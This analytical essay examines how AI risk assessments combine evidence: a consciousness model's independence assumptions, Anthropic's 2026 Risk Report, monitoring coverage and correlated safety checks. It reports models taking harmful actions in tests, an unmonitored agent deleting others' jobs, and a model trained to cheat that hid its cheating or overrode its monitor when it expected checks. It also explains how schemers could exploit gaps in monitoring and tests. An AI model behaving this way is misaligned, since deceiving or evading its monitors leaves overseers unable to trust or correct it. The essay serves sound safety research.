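Anthropic weighed several kinds of evidence when assessing its models' security incidents but did not calculate a combined probability. Other assessments explicitly combine separate judgements. A statistical model of AI consciousness, published in January 2026, multiplies evidence under an assumption of independence. In August, Anthropic expressed the risk of its models causing a catastrophe as products of several terms.

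### An open assumption of independence

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly the evidence favours consciousness, or subjective experience, in different systems. Whether a system is conscious is a separate question from what its goals are, but both questions raise the same problem of overlapping evidence.

Experts disagree about what consciousness requires, so the researchers repeat the calculation for 13 "stances". Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to a central store that broadcasts information to the rest of the system. Others are less formal, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.

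The calculation has three main layers:

- The lowest layer has 206 indicators, such as being made of carbon compounds or solving a certain kind of visual puzzle.
- The middle layer has 20 broader features, such as intelligence and self-modelling, for which the indicators are evidence. Another 70 subfeatures connect the two layers.
- The top layer is consciousness itself, either present or absent. Each stance determines which features count as evidence for it and how strongly.

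Under one typical setting, 75% of conscious systems and 11% of other systems have a given feature. The likelihood ratio for consciousness is then about 6.7 if the feature is present and about 0.3 if it is absent.

Sixteen experts judged how likely each indicator was to be present in the leading language models of about 2024, though only six answered every question. Two experts did the same for chickens. The researchers supplied their own answers for humans and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Every system started with a prior of 1/6.

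| System | Median posterior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 28 |
| Chickens | 49% | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 8% | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.6% | 0.05 |

Shiller and colleagues say it would be a mistake to conclude that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. The posteriors depend heavily on the prior of 1/6, which they chose partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. They tentatively endorse only the comparisons, such as the finding that the evidence against consciousness is much weaker for language models than for ELIZA. With the same prior, ELIZA's posterior of 0.6% would give a likelihood ratio of 0.03.

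The calculation treats features as independent once we know whether the system is conscious, and indicators as independent once we know whether it has the feature they point to. Shiller and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic because many indicators have a common cause, and they warn that it risks double counting. They cite Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. They make the assumption anyway because it keeps the computation manageable. Specifying how correlated indicators depend on one another would be much harder, and the extra parameters would increase the risk of overfitting.

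They also think that the layers reduce the double counting. Indicators of a feature, however many there are, cannot provide more evidence of consciousness than certainty that the feature is present. Suppose, with invented figures, that five indicators each appear in 80% of systems that have the typical feature above and 20% of systems that lack it. Each indicator has a likelihood ratio of 2.4 for consciousness. Multiplying the five ratios gives 86, but treating the indicators as evidence of the feature, and the feature as evidence of consciousness, gives 6.7. If all five indicators record the same fact, the correct ratio is still 2.4, so the layers remove most of the error but not all.

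No such limit applies across features. Two features with ratios of 6.7 each give a combined ratio of 45, even if one ability produces both. In language models, training on human writing is a plausible shared cause, since it could lead a system to describe itself, express preferences and seem like a person whether or not it is conscious.

A further independence assumption errs in the other direction. In each of hundreds of runs, the computer uses the experts' probabilities to decide at random, separately for each indicator, whether it is present. This makes extreme combinations too rare if the indicators tend to occur together. For example, if the experts give two indicators 80% and 90%, separate draws make both present in 72% of runs and both absent in 2%. If the two tend to occur together, both could be present in as many as 80% of cases and absent in as many as 10%.

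Humans get a posterior of just 85%, even though they are the only systems in the table whose consciousness almost nobody doubts, so double counting is not the only large error. Shiller and colleagues blame the low human scores under some stances mainly on a lack of good indicators. A regression could shrink the weights of overlapping indicators, as it did for overlapping symptoms, but it would need data on many systems whose consciousness or lack of it was already known.

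### Averaging the theories

The researchers combine the 13 stances by averaging their posteriors, weighted by how plausible a small panel of experts found each stance. They acknowledge that this step is not Bayesian, and it can make the direction of the evidence depend on the prior. Suppose two equally plausible theories give likelihood ratios of 10 and 1/10. With a prior of 1/6, the posteriors are 67% and 2%, and their average of 34% is above the prior, so the evidence seems to favour consciousness. With a prior of 90%, the posteriors are 99% and 47%, and their average of 73% is below the prior, so the same evidence seems to count against it.

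A true likelihood ratio does not depend on the prior, so the ratios in the table are strictly valid only as summaries for a prior of 1/6. When the researchers tested other priors, the direction of the evidence generally stayed the same.

The 8% for language models is also a median over all the runs rather than an average. The medians for the separate stances range from 2% to 57%, and four of them are above 1/6, so their simple average must be at least 9.6%. Double counting may also exaggerate the disagreement between stances by pushing the estimate too high under stances that find mostly favourable indicators and too low under the others.

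### Anthropic's products of terms

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic assesses whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe through misalignment. Misalignment here roughly means processing that a fully informed person would find clearly objectionable and that could affect what the model does. The assessment covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model for internal use only.

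Anthropic's August assessment covers eight pathways to disaster, such as a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models or escaping the company's control. Anthropic used the same eight in its February report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), the February report listed mitigating factors for each pathway, estimated their strength and added four general claims. The August assessment has a more explicit structure, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sets out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

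The company first sets aside misalignment that someone engineers on purpose and harm through pathways it has not listed. It divides the remaining risk into three types. Known misalignment is the kind it already has reason to believe exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it affects a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type,

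risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent.

Adding the three products gives the total. Anthropic supports the terms with numbered claims, stated in words rather than figures:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Prevention of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
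| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Covered by Claim 4 | Low, allowing for its probability (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but may not be useful, because nobody knows how to measure its terms. Each term is conditional on the ones before it, as in the chain rule, so the formula does not require independence.

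The last term, however, has to be the share of the total expected harm that gets past the safeguards, not the average share over possible incidents. Suppose two incidents are equally likely. One would do 10 units of harm, of which safeguards prevent 90%, and the other would do 1,000 units, of which they prevent 10%. The average harm is 505 and the average unprevented share is 50%, so their product is about 250. The true expected harm is about 450, because the safeguards work worst where the harm is greatest.

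### One premise behind several claims

Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, does not appear in the formula. Covert capabilities here are abilities to undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to judge the models. In Anthropic's tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their chain of thought, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave.

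Most of the other claims rely on this one:

- Claim 2 treats known misalignment as fairly harmless, which assumes that the models are not hiding something worse behind it.
- Claim 3 relies partly on experience with earlier models and partly on alignment tests. Both count against pervasive misalignment only if it would have been visible.
- Claim 4 applies similar reasoning to context-dependent misalignment, with less confidence.
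- Claims 5 and 6 say that safeguards would probably limit the harm, which usually requires someone to notice the misbehaviour.

Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claims 7 and 8, which state that the list of pathways is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, depend on Claim 1 less.

This example uses invented figures to show how a shared premise affects the product for pervasive misalignment. Suppose Claim 1 has a 90% chance of being true and the harm would be equally great either way.

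| | Claim 1 true | Claim 1 false |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pervasive misalignment | 0.1% | 5% |
| Share of harm not prevented | 10% | 90% |

An assessor who takes Claim 1 for granted multiplies 0.1% by 10% and gets 1 in 10,000. A more careful assessor allows for doubt about Claim 1 in each term separately. The average probability of misalignment is 0.59% and the average unprevented share is 18%, so the product is about 1 in 940. But this is still wrong, because the same doubt affects both terms. The correct calculation multiplies within each column and then averages:

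0.9 × 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0046, or about 1 in 220.

If pervasive misalignment exists, the probability that Claim 1 is false rises from 10% to 85%. The unprevented share should then be 78%, not 18%. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to Claim 6 without numbers. He argues that if pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, Anthropic's detection methods have already failed, so the company is unlikely to have prevented the harm.

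Almost all the risk in the example comes from the column where Claim 1 is false. Better evidence for the other claims would barely reduce the total if it also assumed Claim 1. Testing Claim 1 itself would help more, but Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide those capabilities. One limitation Anthropic lists for the assessment is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

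In Claim 3, Anthropic combines evidence in a second way, giving four arguments against unknown pervasive misalignment. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" on each of two arguments, "somewhat unlikely" on each of the other two, and "very unlikely" on all four together. If each argument alone reduced the probability from 50% to 20%, four independent arguments would reduce it to 0.4%.

Combining the four arguments justifies some added confidence because they are not all of one kind. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment both depend on detecting any misalignment that exists. The other two concern how misalignment might arise. One draws on what happened when researchers deliberately designed training to produce it, and the other on whether the processes used for the current models could have done so. A model's ability to hide misalignment affects these two less. But the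 company cannot treat the first two as independent confirmation, because a single failure of detection would undermine both.

Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. An endorsement from Claude would be weak evidence for Claim 1, since a model with covert capabilities could endorse the claim too. But Claude also raised a concern, which Mowshowitz shares, that training might have fitted the models to the alignment assessment itself. Such a criticism can be checked on its merits, whatever the reviewer's motives.

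### Being caught at least once

Part of Claim 5 is the argument that a model that wanted to cause serious harm would probably have to try many times, and that Anthropic would catch it at least once. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the models' activity Anthropic monitors and whether its failures to catch individual attempts are independent.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, lists the monitoring rates. A monitor that reads both prompts and answers covers 25% of potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents. It covers only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. (A second monitor, which reads answers alone, covers some kinds of agent traffic in full.) The table gives the probability that at least one attempt is in the sample if every attempt has the same independent chance.

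| Attempts | 25% monitored | 0.2% monitored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 86% |

An attempt in the sample can still go uncaught, because a second stage filters the alarms before people see them. This filter reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but Mowshowitz notes that in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the correct alarms. If it discards correct alarms at random, repeated attempts will still expose the model, but if it always discards alarms about the same kind of attempt, repeating that kind will not make the model easier to catch.

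Some agents are not monitored at all. In one incident described by ai.rud.is, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to check this against.

The company concedes that a model aware enough of its situation could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. Neither Mythos 5 nor Model 2 named these when asked to guess the system's most important weaknesses. That is reassuring if they answered honestly, but a model planning to use a weakness would have a reason not to name it.

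### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as still very low but higher than before. In August it raised the rating to "low".

The main reason was the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it was choosing the higher rating because its uncertainty had increased.

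This adjustment is reasonable given the example about Claim 1. The chance that an argument's premises are wrong sets a lower limit on the risk, however strong the rest of the argument is. But Anthropic attached no number to either label, so nobody can tell whether one step was enough. Mowshowitz also points out that Claim 8 alone puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low". The overall risk includes that risk, so it could never have been "very low" on the company's own claims.

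Mowshowitz agrees with much of the assessment. He thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, and that Anthropic would probably have noticed pervasive misalignment. He also praises the company for disclosing so much. But he found the arguments weaker than he expected, which made him slightly less confident that the risk is low, and he is inclined to call it "medium".

His objections to Claim 7 are among his strongest. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then explained why each was unlikely. In his view, the company's success against dangers it had planned for is little evidence about dangers it had not thought of. He also doubts that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because the earlier attacks on real systems came to light only in a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI. Those attacks occurred during evaluations rather than ordinary internal work, but they are still evidence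 about how quickly the company notices misbehaviour.

METR's reviews differ in how much independent evidence they use. For its review of the February report on Opus 4.6, METR used outside research and its own measurements of the model's abilities, as well as unpublished material from Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in the reasoning, but they cannot independently confirm the facts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

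METR has also examined Anthropic's separate assessments of the risk that AI could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, notes that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of its tests had become too easy for the models. The 16 responses are not independent, since the staff use the same models and discuss them with one another. For the August report, METR had extensive access to unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but says that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

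### Safety techniques that fail together

Developers who doubt any single safeguard often use several, a strategy called defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025), Leonard Dung and Florian Mai point out that the strategy's value depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons. Extra safeguards would add no protection if they all failed under exactly the same conditions. Dung and Mai therefore compared seven AI safety techniques against seven failure modes, the conditions under which a technique may not work, to see how much the techniques' weaknesses overlap.

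This comparison relies on reasoning about how the techniques work, not on a count of joint failures. It can identify techniques that might fail together, but estimating how often they do also requires knowing how common each failure mode is. Suppose two techniques each fail 20% of the time, share one failure mode, and otherwise fail independently. If the shared mode occurs 1% of the time, both fail about 4.6% of the time, close to the 4% that full independence would give. If it occurs 15% of the time, both fail about 15.3% of the time. A table that only marks shared failure modes would look the same in both cases.

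### Three clean results

The same calculation applies to checks for misalignment. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of misaligned models and wrongly flag 10% of aligned ones, and 10% of models are misaligned. A clean result from one check has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for misalignment. If the checks are conditionally independent, three clean results have a combined ratio of 0.22³, or about 0.011, and the probability of misalignment falls from 10% to 0.12%.

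Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from one shared blind spot. All three checks then miss the same 10% of misaligned models. To keep the total at 20%, each check must miss 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, of the other misaligned models, and these misses are independent. The probability that a misaligned model passes all three checks is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101,

where independence would give 0.008. Among 10,000 models, 6,561 of the 9,000 sound ones pass all three checks in both versions. They are joined by 8 misaligned models if the misses are independent and by 101 if there is a blind spot. The posterior in the second case is about 1.5%, more than 12 times as high.

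| Clean results | Posterior if independent | Posterior with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.55% | 1.50% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.52% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.000003% | 3.1% |

From the third check on, each further clean result makes misalignment slightly more likely, because a sound model would usually have set off a false alarm by the tenth check, while a model in the blind spot never sets one off. This assumes false alarms are independent. If they all came from the same few sound models, further clean results would neither raise the probability of misalignment nor bring it below 1.1%.

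One more check unaffected by the blind spot would be far more informative than seven affected by it. With the same error rates, a clean result from that check would reduce the probability from 1.5% to about 0.34%.

### Blind spots made on purpose

A substance in a patient's blood may set off several tests, but it does not change in response to which tests a laboratory runs. A scheming model might adapt to its developers' checks. If it recognised a test, it could behave well, describe its aims as harmless and keep suspicious reasoning out of its chain of thought. All three checks would then come back clean because of a single decision to appear safe.

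Suppose the models in the blind spot are exactly the schemers, who therefore make up 1% of all models at the start. After three clean results, the probability that a model is misaligned has fallen from 10% to 1.5%, but the probability that it is a schemer has risen from 1% to 1.5%. The checks have removed nearly all the misaligned models except the schemers. Similarly, Mowshowitz thinks that evaluation awareness could weaken alignment tests in general, and that it weakens them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

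Anthropic researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, including cheating. When they presented a coding test as an evaluation of cheating, the model cheated significantly less and often reasoned that the evaluators did not want it to cheat. The version without this training did not change its behaviour significantly. When told that someone would check for cheating, the trained model often tried to hide its cheating or override the monitor.

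The model was not consistent, and in two settings it kept cheating even though it had been told about the test. It also lacked the hidden long-term aim that a schemer would have. But its training gave it both a reason to cheat and a reason to look honest when it expected a test for cheating. Estimates based on models without such reasons could therefore seriously understate how often several checks would fail together on a model with them. The estimates could also become outdated as models get better at recognising tests.

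For monitoring, Mowshowitz suggests that every output should have a small random chance of being checked, however harmless it looks. A model cannot plan its misbehaviour to avoid checks it cannot predict, so each further attempt would lower its chance of escaping every check. Random checks would not help, though, if the model could also make the misbehaviour look harmless to the monitor.
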